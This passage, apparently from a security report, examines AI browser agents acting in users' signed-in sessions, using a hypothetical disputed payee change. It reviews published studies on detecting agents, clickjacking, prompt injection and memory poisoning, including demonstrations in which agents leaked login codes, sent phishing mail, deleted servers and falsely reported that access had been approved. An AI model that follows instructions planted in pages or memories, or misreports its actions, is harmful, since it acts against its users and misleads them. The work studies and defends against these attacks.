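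Their explanation of the signal is more convincing than the perfect score. They attribute the signal to the automation tool, which doesn't produce the stream of small pointer and wheel movements that a physical mouse does. That agrees with the jumping pointers in Wang and colleagues' data. It also means that the detector recognises a method of control, which a developer can change without changing the model.

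### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar agents

A detector on a real website will encounter tasks and agents that its designers never tested. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. When the classifier used only behaviour, its F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Adding browser characteristics brought the scores back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the same agent environments appeared in training and testing, so these scores may not hold for a new user on a different computer.

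The classifier had no category for agents it hadn't seen, and Wang and colleagues say it wasn't designed to identify them. It clearly separated agents from people, and this may hold for new agents that move the pointer the way the tested ones did, but the researchers didn't check.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on unfamiliar models, although it addresses a different problem. The researchers assumed that the visitor was an agent and tried to identify which of 14 models was driving it. With one control program, they reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 for individual models. Performance fell almost to chance when they trained on one control program and tested on another, but training on both raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

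They also left one model out of the training data at a time and checked whether the classifier could recognise it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, but only 0.38 for one model on a shopping task. These figures suggest that a detector needs new examples whenever an agent's developers change how it operates the browser, though they don't measure how often a site would mistake an agent for a person.

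Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots. It probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. This is a useful warning for anyone relying on those controls, but the comparison favours Wang and colleagues' classifier, which they had trained on all seven agents.

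### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if most visitors are human. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents drive 5% of the sessions on the accounting site. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the human sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions:

- 500 are agent-driven, and the detector flags 475 of them.
- 9,500 are human, and the detector flags 190 of them.

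That makes 665 flags, of which 475 are correct:

475 / (475 + 190) ≈ 0.71

If agents drive 5% of sessions, about 71% of the flags are right, and in the other 29% the site would attribute a person's session to an agent. A session without a flag is very probably human, because agents drive only 25 of the 9,335 unflagged sessions. If agents drove 1% of sessions, only 32% of the same detector's flags would be right.

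The rate of false alarms on people therefore matters a great deal, but the experiments don't measure it very precisely. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, which included about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of people would get through 109 independent sessions without an error about one time in nine, and these sessions weren't fully independent because each student repeated each task three times. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't rule out a 2% false-alarm rate. The participants were also undergraduates, and older users or people who rely on accessibility software may move and type quite differently.

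A false flag may be tolerable if the user only has to enter a code from their phone. But 71% is weak evidence that Dana didn't add a payee.

### Labelling a single click

In the payee dispute, correctly flagging Dana's session as one that involved an agent would settle very little, because everybody already agrees that it did. The firm wants to know whether Dana or the agent made one particular click.

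The detectors in these studies mostly rely on patterns that appear only over many events, such as the average gap between keystrokes or how much the gaps vary. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy by combining request timing, TLS fingerprints, request headers and behaviour on the page. After only three requests, the F1 score was just over 0.6. Wang and colleagues' classifier approached its best performance after about a minute of activity when it used browser characteristics, and after about three minutes when it didn't. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that identification improved steadily with more events.

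A mixed session also disrupts the patterns. If Dana clicks between two of the agent's actions, the pauses before and after her click depend on both her and the agent. Browser characteristics don't change during the session, so they can't distinguish her actions from the agent's. Each of these experiments gave one label to a whole session in which one party was in control throughout, so their error rates don't apply directly to a session where control switches between user and agent.

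For a single action, pointer movement is the most promising sign of who acted. If the site recorded a smooth movement towards "Save payee" just before the click, Dana probably clicked it, given how current agents behave. A click without movement is weaker evidence that the agent acted, because Dana could have tapped on a phone or pressed Enter, neither of which moves a pointer.

Researchers who run online surveys have a related problem when participants use an AI model for some of their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording keystroke timing, pointer paths and window switches, which can show where in a session a participant may have used a model. Window switches would be less useful in Dana's case because her agent can keep working in one tab while she reads another.

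Suppose a detector for single actions were nevertheless built, and it was as accurate as the hypothetical one for sessions. In a session of 100 actions, the agent performs 90 and Dana performs 10. The detector flags 95% of the agent's actions and 2% of Dana's, so on average 4.5 of the agent's actions and 9.8 of Dana's go unflagged. The site would attribute all of these to Dana, although nearly a third would be the agent's. The share would be even higher in sessions where the agent did almost everything, and Dana would have the most reason to say the click wasn't hers in those sessions.

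## Experiments on agents misled while signed in

Dana's claim that she never added the payee is more believable if outsiders can easily mislead an agent in a signed-in session. Security researchers have tested this with pages that disguise a button or give the agent instructions. Most published cases are single demonstrations that an attack can work, but Hossen and some AI developers have also counted how often attacks succeed.

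### Clicks that land on the wrong thing

In the Microsoft study, Jones and colleagues sort the dangers of computer-use agents into seven kinds, one of which they call "identity ambiguity and over-delegation." Identity ambiguity is the problem in Dana's log. Over-delegation means that an agent goes beyond what its user intended to automate, because nothing makes it ask for permission again or checks what a button really does. Identity ambiguity hides over-delegation, since an agent that exceeds its task looks like a user exercising her rights.

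Jones and colleagues built an imitation blog and asked Operator to enter it and summarise the latest post. The button for entering the blog lay over a hidden payment form from another site. Operator clicked the button and submitted a simulated payment in the signed-in user's name, without asking for confirmation.

This is clickjacking with an agent in place of the person. A person would probably have clicked the same button, and a ban on frames should prevent the payment in either case. It is more worrying that the agent didn't ask the user to confirm the payment. Jones and colleagues explain that agents usually judge from context whether an action is sensitive enough to need the user's approval, so an agent that mistakes a payment button for the entrance to a blog has no reason to ask.

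The researchers partly blame timing, because Operator plans a click from a screenshot and the page may change before the click happens. But as they describe the test, the hidden form was already on the page, so a newer screenshot wouldn't have revealed it. To detect it, Operator would have had to check what the button did as well as how it looked.

The Operator test is a case study, and Jones and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. They tried similar attacks on several other agents, which they don't name, and found the same weaknesses, but they give no counts for those either. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which has since put mitigations in place. The case shows how an agent can make a payment by mistake, but it is poor evidence about how today's agents behave.

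Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, define this kind of failure more generally. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

*e*<sub>actual</sub> ≠ *e*<sub>perceived</sub>,

where *e*<sub>perceived</sub> is the button or other element that the model intended to click and *e*<sub>actual</sub> is the one at that point on the real screen. They give three causes. The model may misjudge where a button is, the screen may change between the screenshot and the click, or malicious software may alter the screenshot before the model receives it.

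This definition covers an agent that simply misses the button it was aiming for, even though nobody has borrowed anyone's authority. The comparison with Hardy's compiler fits better when someone else deliberately causes the mistake, as in a demonstration by Liu and colleagues. They imagine a shared computer where agents help security analysts handle alerts. Malicious software swaps the images of two buttons in the screenshot, one for acknowledging an alert and one for resetting administrator credentials. A model that chooses the harmless button then clicks the dangerous one.

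Liu and colleagues ran no model in this demonstration. A script made the swap and clicked where a deceived model would have clicked. This confirmed that a click there opens the reset dialog. It didn't test whether a model would be deceived, but a model would have no way to notice so clean a swap. A bigger objection is that an attacker who controls the software between the model and the screen could send the click directly.

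The swap also creates a false record. The agent's trace would contain the altered screenshot and a matching click on what looks like the harmless button. Only a screenshot taken directly from the display, independently of the program that writes the trace, would reveal the alteration.

Liu and colleagues also argue that such an attack would pass for an ordinary mistake, because they say agents already miss their intended target in 56.7% of actions. That figure comes from a benchmark of complete desktop tasks, and an agent can fail a task without clicking on the wrong thing, so it is probably much too high for misclicks. The argument still holds if misclicks are common enough that one more would go unnoticed.

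The proposed defence is a separate program that checks each click before it happens. It compares the area around the click with pictures of permitted and restricted buttons, and the model's stated reason for the click with examples of acceptable and unacceptable reasons. In a test of 1,040 simulated clicks in 260 screenshots of professional software, the best version stopped 87.4% of the wrong clicks and 11.2% of the right ones. At that rate, it would wrongly stop five or six of every 50 correct clicks.

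In a test with 13 scenarios, the program blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six harmless ones. Liu and colleagues say that only one of those seven involved a mismatch between the model's intention and its target. The program caught the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous. It also can't check what an agent has typed. The "Save payee" button looks the same whichever bank account is in the form, and an agent that has accepted an invoice's instructions may give an ordinary reason for pressing it.

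### Instructions on the page

Operator was trying to do what its user had asked. In other attacks, text on a page gives the agent something else to do.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack of this kind on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. They found it in July 2025 while working for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent. In their demonstration, the user opens a discussion on Reddit and presses a button to summarise the page. One of the comments contains concealed instructions. Comet then:

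1. looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account
2. had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address
3. read the code in Gmail, where she was already signed in
4. posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment.

With those two items, the attacker could take over her Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for a summary.

The comment's writer had no right to read the user's mail, but the agent did, and the comment made the agent read it. Comet was therefore a confused deputy in the broad sense. The attack also shows a weakness in asking for a fresh login code, because many services send codes by email, where a signed-in agent can read them. The reply presumably appeared under the user's Reddit account, so Reddit's records would show that she published her own login code.

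Perplexity acknowledged the problem and put in a first fix within two days, but Chaikin and Sahib found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work. They published their findings a week later, then found in further testing that Comet was still partly vulnerable and reported the problem again.

This too is a single demonstration with no measured success rate, and it comes from a company with a competing product. But Perplexity accepted the report, and a security firm it had hired to test Comet's AI features before launch had reached similar results. The firm used four injection techniques to extract private information from a user's Gmail, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* adds that the Brave team's later disclosures showed that Comet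 wasn't an isolated case.

Demonstrations a year later support him. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity attacked five browser agents by placing instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. Claude's browser extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. It also got into accounts protected by one-time codes by waiting for the codes to arrive by email, much as Comet had. Gemini in Chrome deleted servers the user rented from Amazon.

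Gemini was nevertheless the hardest of the five to mislead, and Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't think them worth fixing. Conference speakers present the attacks that worked, so these cases show that signed-in agents were still vulnerable in mid-2026, but not how many attempts failed.

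### Hossen's access requests

Hossen repeated the same attacks many times and counted the results at the service that received the agent's requests. He ran the tests in June 2026 on the open-source agent Browser Use, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its model. The agent read pages as text, without screenshots. All the websites ran on Hossen's own machine, and the service treated every request from the agent's browser as coming from a signed-in user.

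In one scenario, a support engineer asks the agent to read a page about exporting billing data and summarise the next steps. The request doesn't mention access, but a two-sentence note on the page presents an access approval as a required first step. The page links to a consent screen, where people can let one program use their account with another. On this screen, a program called Billing Export Helper requests access to the company's billing workspace.

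The other scenario involves a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends notice of events. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. The guide gives an outside address, and if the agent registers it, whoever controls that address will receive the company's billing events. The user delegated some setup work but never chose where the billing information should go.

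Hossen compared what happened without a defence with what happened when the service checked each request against the user's task.

| Test | Access grants completed | Webhooks registered |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 53 | 0 of 17 |
| Task named the action, check at the service | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |

All 73 undefended attacks succeeded. In every access run, the requested access appeared on the consent screen as a code containing the word "privileged". Ten of these runs also used a screen with an instruction to review the details before approving, but the instruction made no difference.

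To test whether the note caused these actions, Hossen replaced it with a harmless one and ran the same tasks 92 times. The agent never sent an access or webhook request. In 72 of those runs, the page also lacked a link to the consent screen, so the agent had little opportunity to approve anything. The other 20 runs are better evidence because the integration guide still linked to the settings page where an agent could register a webhook.

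The attacker's perfect score came from tests in which Hossen used one direct, clearly visible note per scenario, so it doesn't show that any note would work on any agent. In smaller side tests on a different version of the pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. When Hossen made the note less direct and moved it into small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

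### A written policy and a changed page

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to approve access the user didn't request. Hossen told the agent that only the user's task could authorize access, that text on web pages was untrusted, and that it should refuse unrelated approvals. With this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 attacks. Without it, the model had approved access in all 45 of its runs on these pages, so the instruction probably helped a little. It may also have interfered with legitimate approvals, since the agent didn't complete the approval in one of the ten runs where the user had asked for it.

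The same instruction appeared to work much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code, named the parties' roles in the web addresses and used the standard terms of consent screens. With ten runs on each version, the exact rates are very uncertain. But if the instruction worked equally well on both, a split at least as uneven as seven successful attacks to one would happen only about one time in fifty.

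The two versions differed in several ways at once, so Hossen can't say which difference mattered. He thinks the model was probably responding to the labels. If so, researchers who test a defence on pages that label the attack may greatly overestimate how well the defence works, because an attacker has no reason to label the attack.

### A check at the service

Hossen's other defence has the service check requests, without changing the model's instructions. Before the agent starts, the service receives what he calls the authority envelope, a list of the access grants or webhook addresses that the user's task authorizes. The service then rejects any request for a grant or address that isn't on the list. If the user asks for a summary, the list is empty because that task authorizes no access.

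In all 70 attacks with this check, the agent sent the unauthorized request. It often tried again after being rejected, so the 70 runs produced 103 requests, and the service rejected every one. The check allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

A correctly written check was almost certain to produce the zero in the table, because the attack tasks had empty lists and the agent had no other route to the action. The result does show that the agents were as easy to steer as before, and that the service could stop the action without making the model more resistant.

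The near-miss test is a harder test of the list because the page nearly matches the task. The user authorizes Billing Export Helper to use an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the consent screen requests access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 didn't submit it in any of eight runs and explained in its answers that the accounts didn't match.

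A list that named only the program would not have blocked Claude's approvals, so the list has to be as specific as the request. GPT-5.5 noticed when a page contradicted the task, but it approved access in all eight undefended attacks, where the task didn't mention access. Most everyday requests leave out a lot, and GPT-5.5 seems to have handled omissions less well than contradictions.

Hossen's service had two advantages over an ordinary website: information that an agent was in control, and a correct list supplied in advance. He produced that list with a program that recognised two fixed forms of request, or wrote it by hand. Interpreting a request like "deal with this month's invoices" would require a more sophisticated method, and any mistake would either block an action the user wanted or permit one she didn't. Every webhook address in the experiment's guides was the attacker's, so the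 results don't show how often the rule would block a legitimate one.

The check also protects only the actions a service applies it to. Hossen points out that an attacker could direct the agent to another form with the same effect. For example, if Dana's accounting site checked new payees but not changes to existing ones, an attacker could use an invoice to tell the agent to replace a real supplier's account number.

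The tests also lacked some important safeguards. The service had no login step and did not require the user to confirm her identity again before approving access. Browser Use ran without the classifiers and confirmation prompts that companies add to their own products. The 73 successes came from two models in a bare test setup, so there would probably have been fewer in a commercial browser agent.

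### What the agents told their users

The service blocked the approval in 53 access attacks, but in 49 of them the agent's final answer still passed the note's instruction on to the user, listing approval of the access request as a next step. In two others, the agent falsely stated that the access had been approved. The agent never mentioned in these answers that the instruction was outside the user's task.

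Vague error messages may have caused the false reports. The access service's message indicated only that the review could not be completed. The webhook service's message made clear that it couldn't add the address, and every agent in those runs correctly reported a failure. Clearer messages might therefore prevent some false reports, but Hossen recommends sending the service's decision to the user directly rather than through the agent's summary.

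The 49 recommendations complicate attribution further. Suppose Dana's agent fails to add the payee and lists this in its summary as an unfinished step. Dana trusts the summary, opens the form and adds the payee herself. The log entry "dana added a payee" is now true, and a perfect detector would confirm that a person clicked. But whoever wrote the invoice still caused those payment details to be entered. An investigator would find this out only by comparing the agent's summary with the invoice.

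### Developers' own success rates

In November 2025 Anthropic reported browser tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Hossen tested. Attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against the model alone and 2.4% with the company's improved safeguards. By contrast, in Hossen's main tests the notes succeeded in every undefended run with the same model.

Both results can be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's attacker is a program that adapts its attacks and gets 100 attempts in each test environment, and the success rate is the share of all those attempts that worked. In a hypothetical test with ten environments, an attacker that succeeded 12 times in each would have a success rate of 12%, even though it got through in all ten. Hossen's rate is the share of runs in which one particular note worked. An attacker who has found such a note doesn't need to make the failed attempts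 that would lower the average.

Even for a single model, an attacker's success depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a first attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In coding tasks, the rate for the same model was zero. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some test scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

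Anthropic published more recent browser results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks issued at its release. The rates below are for models without additional safeguards. Extended thinking is a setting in which the model reasons longer before it acts.

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
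| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

These improvements are large but not steady. Opus 4.8 was much easier to mislead when it thought for longer, and Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7% with extended thinking. So a user can't assume that a newer or more capable model resists injection better.

With safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is the best result in any of these tests, but Anthropic chose the scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of hostile pages, the result would be compatible with failure on about 2% of the rest. Comparing it with the 3.70% in the table doesn't show how much the safeguards helped, because that figure probably counts individual attempts rather than scenarios (3.70% of 129 is 4.8, which isn't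 a whole number).

Comparing developers is even harder. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 contains a single injection score, based on known attacks that arrive through connectors (links to outside services such as email). The card gives no browser rate to compare with Hossen's results for GPT-5.5. Google published no injection figures for the Gemini 3 models. A company that reports 31.5% may just have tested more than one that reports nothing.

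The tests also differ in what counts as success. Hossen counted an attack as successful when the service granted access or registered a webhook that the task hadn't authorized. Each took one button press or one short form. Comet had to complete several steps across three websites, and any step could have failed. Even against the same agent, an attack that needs one click will usually succeed more often than one that needs ten.

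These rates describe what happens once an agent meets an attack. Most invoices contain no attack, so the rates don't give the probability that an invoice steered Dana's agent. Once the firm has found instructions in the invoice, it can run a much more relevant test by giving the same invoice and request to the same version of the agent perhaps twenty times, in a test account with the same safeguards. If the agent adds the payee in most runs, the invoice becomes a likely explanation, though Dana could still have been the one who added it. If the agent never adds the payee, the invoice becomes a less likely explanation, unless the provider has changed the model or its safeguards since that morning.

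## Authority and memory that outlast the task

In the attacks described so far, an agent read hostile text and acted on it within a single task. An agent that keeps its memory and logins can act on such text days after reading it. This agent works in a persistent session, meaning that its login, memory or permissions remain in force after the task that needed them.

### What carries over

Products differ in what they keep and for how long. For Dana's agent, the usual pattern would be roughly this:

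| What persists | Who can write it | Who can act on it later | When it ends | What shows its origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login cookie | The site, after Dana signs in | Anyone operating that browser | When it expires or Dana signs out | The site's record of the sign-in, without the task |
| Saved memory | Dana, the agent, and indirectly the writer of anything the agent reads | The agent, in any conversation that retrieves it | When someone deletes or replaces it | Often only its own wording |
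| Open tab | Dana or the agent | Whoever uses the browser next | When someone closes it | Browser history, without who opened it |
| Scheduled job | Dana, or the agent in her name | The agent, with nobody present | After its last run, or when someone cancels it | The instruction, but not what prompted it |
| Standing grant, such as a connected app's access | Dana, or an agent that presses "Approve" | The app, even with the browser closed | When someone revokes it | An approval under Dana's name |

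A saved memory gives the agent no authority, but it can influence how the agent uses Dana's authority. An outsider who can't log in as Dana can still write a document that the agent turns into a memory. Hardy's compiler received the file name and opened the file in the same run, but in a persistent session, the agent can receive a bank account number days before it uses Dana's authority to act on it.

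### Delegation drift

Jones and colleagues use the term "delegation drift" for when an agent keeps its assumptions about its authority beyond the time or task its user had in mind. For example, the agent treats permission for one task as permission for later ones.

Permission can outlast its task through the software around the model or through the model's own reasoning. If Dana once chose "always allow edits on this site", the software will apply that rule to every later edit there. If the agent's memory contains "Dana lets me update supplier records", the model may treat that as permission for a change she never considered. The rule's effect is predictable, but the memory's effect depends on how the model interprets it.

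Authorization drift can happen without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes cases in which an agent keeps the state of a one-off task or schedules follow-up work that nobody authorized. Each step may look reasonable even though the result exceeds what the user allowed.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding task in which an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file, gets access to the second when it needs it, and loses that access when that part of the work is finished. Office work often has no clear point at which access should end. For example, a request to "keep our supplier records up to date" doesn't specify when the agent's permission should stop, because the work is never finished.

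### Dana's week

Suppose that on Monday 14 September 2026, Dana signs in to the accounting site and gives her agent that instruction. When the agent asks whether it may edit supplier records, she chooses "always allow". It corrects two phone numbers.

On Tuesday 15 September, Dana asks the agent to summarize a delivery contract that someone has emailed to her. One sentence in the contract, addressed to AI assistants, claims that she wants payments to Northgate Timber, an existing supplier, to go to an account ending in 4471. The agent writes a good summary and saves the claim as one of her preferences, but it changes nothing on the accounting site.

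On Friday 18 September, she asks the agent to prepare the week's supplier payments. It retrieves the saved preference, notices that Northgate's record has a different account number, and changes it. The site logs "dana edited a payee".

| Day | Checks that passed | What they established | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Dana's password and her approval of edits | She wanted that morning's corrections | A limit on the approval |
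| Tuesday | Dana's access to the contract | The agent could read it for her | Her confirmation of a payment preference, with its source shown |
| Friday | The cookie, the account's permissions and Monday's approval | Her account may edit payees | Her confirmation of the new account number |

Dana's approval on Monday was valid for that day's corrections. It still matched the action on Friday, but Dana had never approved a change of bank account. The best chance to catch the false preference was on Tuesday, because the agent had both the contract and the memory in front of it. By Friday, a filter for hostile instructions would find only what appeared to be Dana's own preference.

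The accounting site's log contains no record of Tuesday's events because they didn't involve the site. The agent's trace from Friday may include the saved preference, but the preference lists Dana as its source. Only Tuesday's trace connects the preference to the contract, and an investigator would need a reason to look there. If the memory system had stored the contract's name with the preference, and kept it whenever the preference changed, the investigator could trace the preference back to the contract.

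The missing link can also mislead a careful investigation. If the firm repeats Friday's request in a fresh test account, the agent has no planted memory and doesn't change Northgate's number, which would make it look as if Dana made the change herself. A fair test has to start from a copy of the agent's memory as it was on Friday morning.

### Planting a memory from outside

In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, disclosed that when a signed-in user opens a malicious page, a forged request can save hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The instructions can then affect later conversations on any device where she uses the account. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for code and ChatGPT added code from an outside server. ChatGPT also showed a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss.

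LayerX presented this as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, but said it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas kept them signed in by default and stopped only 6 of 103 malicious pages in LayerX's test. LayerX gave no success rate for the memory attack itself and withheld the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check it.

LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI. Neither its disclosure nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a reply from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether OpenAI confirmed or fixed the flaw. According to The Hacker News, planted instructions stay until the user deletes them in the settings, so a fix that only stopped new instructions from being planted would not remove existing ones.

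Putting an unguessable secret in the genuine form, the standard defence against forged requests, should stop this attack. It wouldn't help with Dana's contract, because there the agent writes the memory itself.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested that route in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They used one AI model to write attack texts and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. They then measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, whether the memory was retrieved in a later conversation, and whether the assistant acted on it.

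The rates below are for false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files. The later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Stored the memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
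| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The last column, the one most likely to appear in a headline, leaves out the attacks that failed at the first two steps. Pulipaka and colleagues report success rates for the whole sequence of between 3% and 66% on related requests and at most 5% on unrelated ones. The 3% is presumably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored the false memory but often acted on it when it was there.

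They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of them. This confirms that real products can store such memories, but the typical rate may be much lower, since these attacks had already worked in the laboratory. The test covered only the first step of the attack.

### How long a planted memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through longer stretches of work. They added the text once, to something the agent read during its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task began as a new conversation, so the text could reach later tasks only through the agent's memory. They compared five memory systems, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

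A plain attack text changed what the agent did in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. The refined text worked in 4% to 26% of the tasks where the agent first read it, and in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The rate was higher in later tasks for all five systems, partly because the researchers had refined the text for those tasks. Still, if nothing goes wrong during the task in which an agent reads a document, that is weak evidence that the document was harmless.

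An attacker may want the first day to be uneventful. The attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) is meant to stay unobtrusive while the agent processes the text that carries it. *MemVenom* (2026) studies web agents whose planted memories do nothing until a later page contains a trigger. *MemHarmBench* (2026) reports cases in which a planted rule changed an important decision while the rest of the task went normally. Dana could likewise get a complete and otherwise normal payment run with one wrong account number.

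Planted text also spreads, because an agent that acts on a false memory may save a note about what it did, and that note repeats the instruction. With the refined attacks, among later tasks that retrieved planted text, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one such copy or rewritten entry. Deleting the original might therefore not be enough.

In runs of up to 60 tasks, the effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and the others' to between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks. Even with these low rates per task, 45% of these runs in the system called Memora included at least one successful attack.

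These agents called software tools directly instead of clicking through web pages, so the percentages may not carry over to a browser agent. The fuller memories are probably closer to what an assistant has after months with one user. But Dana's request on Friday was closely related to the planted preference, and Pulipaka and colleagues found the attacks most effective in such cases.

### Approvals that keep working

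The false memory led the agent to try to change Northgate's account, and Monday's "always allow" let it try without asking first. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined such saved approvals in eight coding agents and found four that stored reusable permission. In Goose, the approvals from a single harmless task covered every later action that would otherwise have needed approval, while in Codex, those from 64 tasks covered about 12% of such actions.

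To measure the effect on attacks, the researchers reproduced such approval rules around 508 prompt-injection tests. They split an attack's success into three parts: how often the model attempts the harmful action, how often the software lets an attempt through without asking, and how often such an action achieves the attacker's aim. For GPT-4.1, with approvals from 64 earlier tasks that each covered a whole tool, the result was

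0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

With no saved approvals, GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action almost as often, in 36.8% of cases. But the success rate was zero, because the software would have asked the user every time and the test counted only attacks that went through without asking. The saved approvals had removed the user's chance to object but had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

Saved approvals matter less when the model resists the attack. For each number of earlier tasks tested, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a harmful action in only one case, and no attack on it succeeded.

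Narrower approvals helped. For GPT-4.1, success fell from 27.9% to 8.8% when each approval covered a limited group of resources, and to 2.9% when it covered one exact resource. It didn't reach zero because a later task can involve the same resource for a different purpose. For instance, approval to edit Northgate's record would cover changing either its phone number or its bank account.

### Stopping the agent

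Suppose Dana notices the changed account number on Friday and closes the chat. That may not stop the agent. A cloud browser can keep working after she shuts her laptop, a scheduled job runs on its own trigger, and a connected app uses a grant that doesn't depend on the chat. Signing out of the accounting site should cancel the cookie but leave the app's grant active.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why even a proper cancellation can fail. The common agent protocols treat cancelling as a request, and the work may already be too far along to stop. Revoking a credential disables it, but the agent may have already used it to obtain another, or to place a job in a queue that won't check the original credential again.

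They argue that a full stop in the middle of a task takes three steps:

1. The issuer retires the authority, so nobody can obtain new credentials or start new jobs under it.
2. Every service that could still act on the old authority installs a block that rejects it.
3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its block, including every job it passed to another service.

The third step is necessary because a job can be in transit between two services while both correctly report that they have no work left.

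Zhu and Wang used a small test suite to check what happened to an action that an agent had already scheduled. The action went through in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the run where it only retired the authority. It failed in both runs that added the block. The tests were simulations without real services, so they support the reasoning but don't show how an actual accounting site would behave.

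If a service offers no way to check for remaining work, block it or let it expire, Zhu and Wang also classify the procedure's result as indeterminate and don't assume success after a timeout. Dana may well face this with an ordinary website. She can sign out everywhere, remove connected apps, cancel scheduled jobs and search the agent's memory for the account number, but she can't be sure that no work is still pending. If the bank has already sent the money, revocation won't bring it back. If the agent is also working for Lee under his permissions, stopping everything would stop that work too.

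*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It describes revoking delegated permissions as a largely unaddressed problem, especially when only part of a delegation has to end.

### What expiry and isolation would cost

The safest agent would forget everything and lose all its permissions after each task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, tying each approval to one task reduced the attacks to zero for every model, but it also meant that saved approvals could not be reused, which is the reason for saving them. Dana would have to sign in and explain her suppliers again, and she would have to approve the same routine edits every week, so she might soon approve them without looking.

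Expiry also helps less with planted memories than it seems to. If the accounting site had ended Dana's session overnight, she would have signed in again on Friday because she wanted the payments done, and the assistant could then have acted on the old memory through her new login. Short login sessions are much more useful against scheduled jobs, which can't proceed if nobody is there to sign in. Expiring the memory itself would have worked only if the limit had been under three days, which would leave the assistant with little persistent memory.

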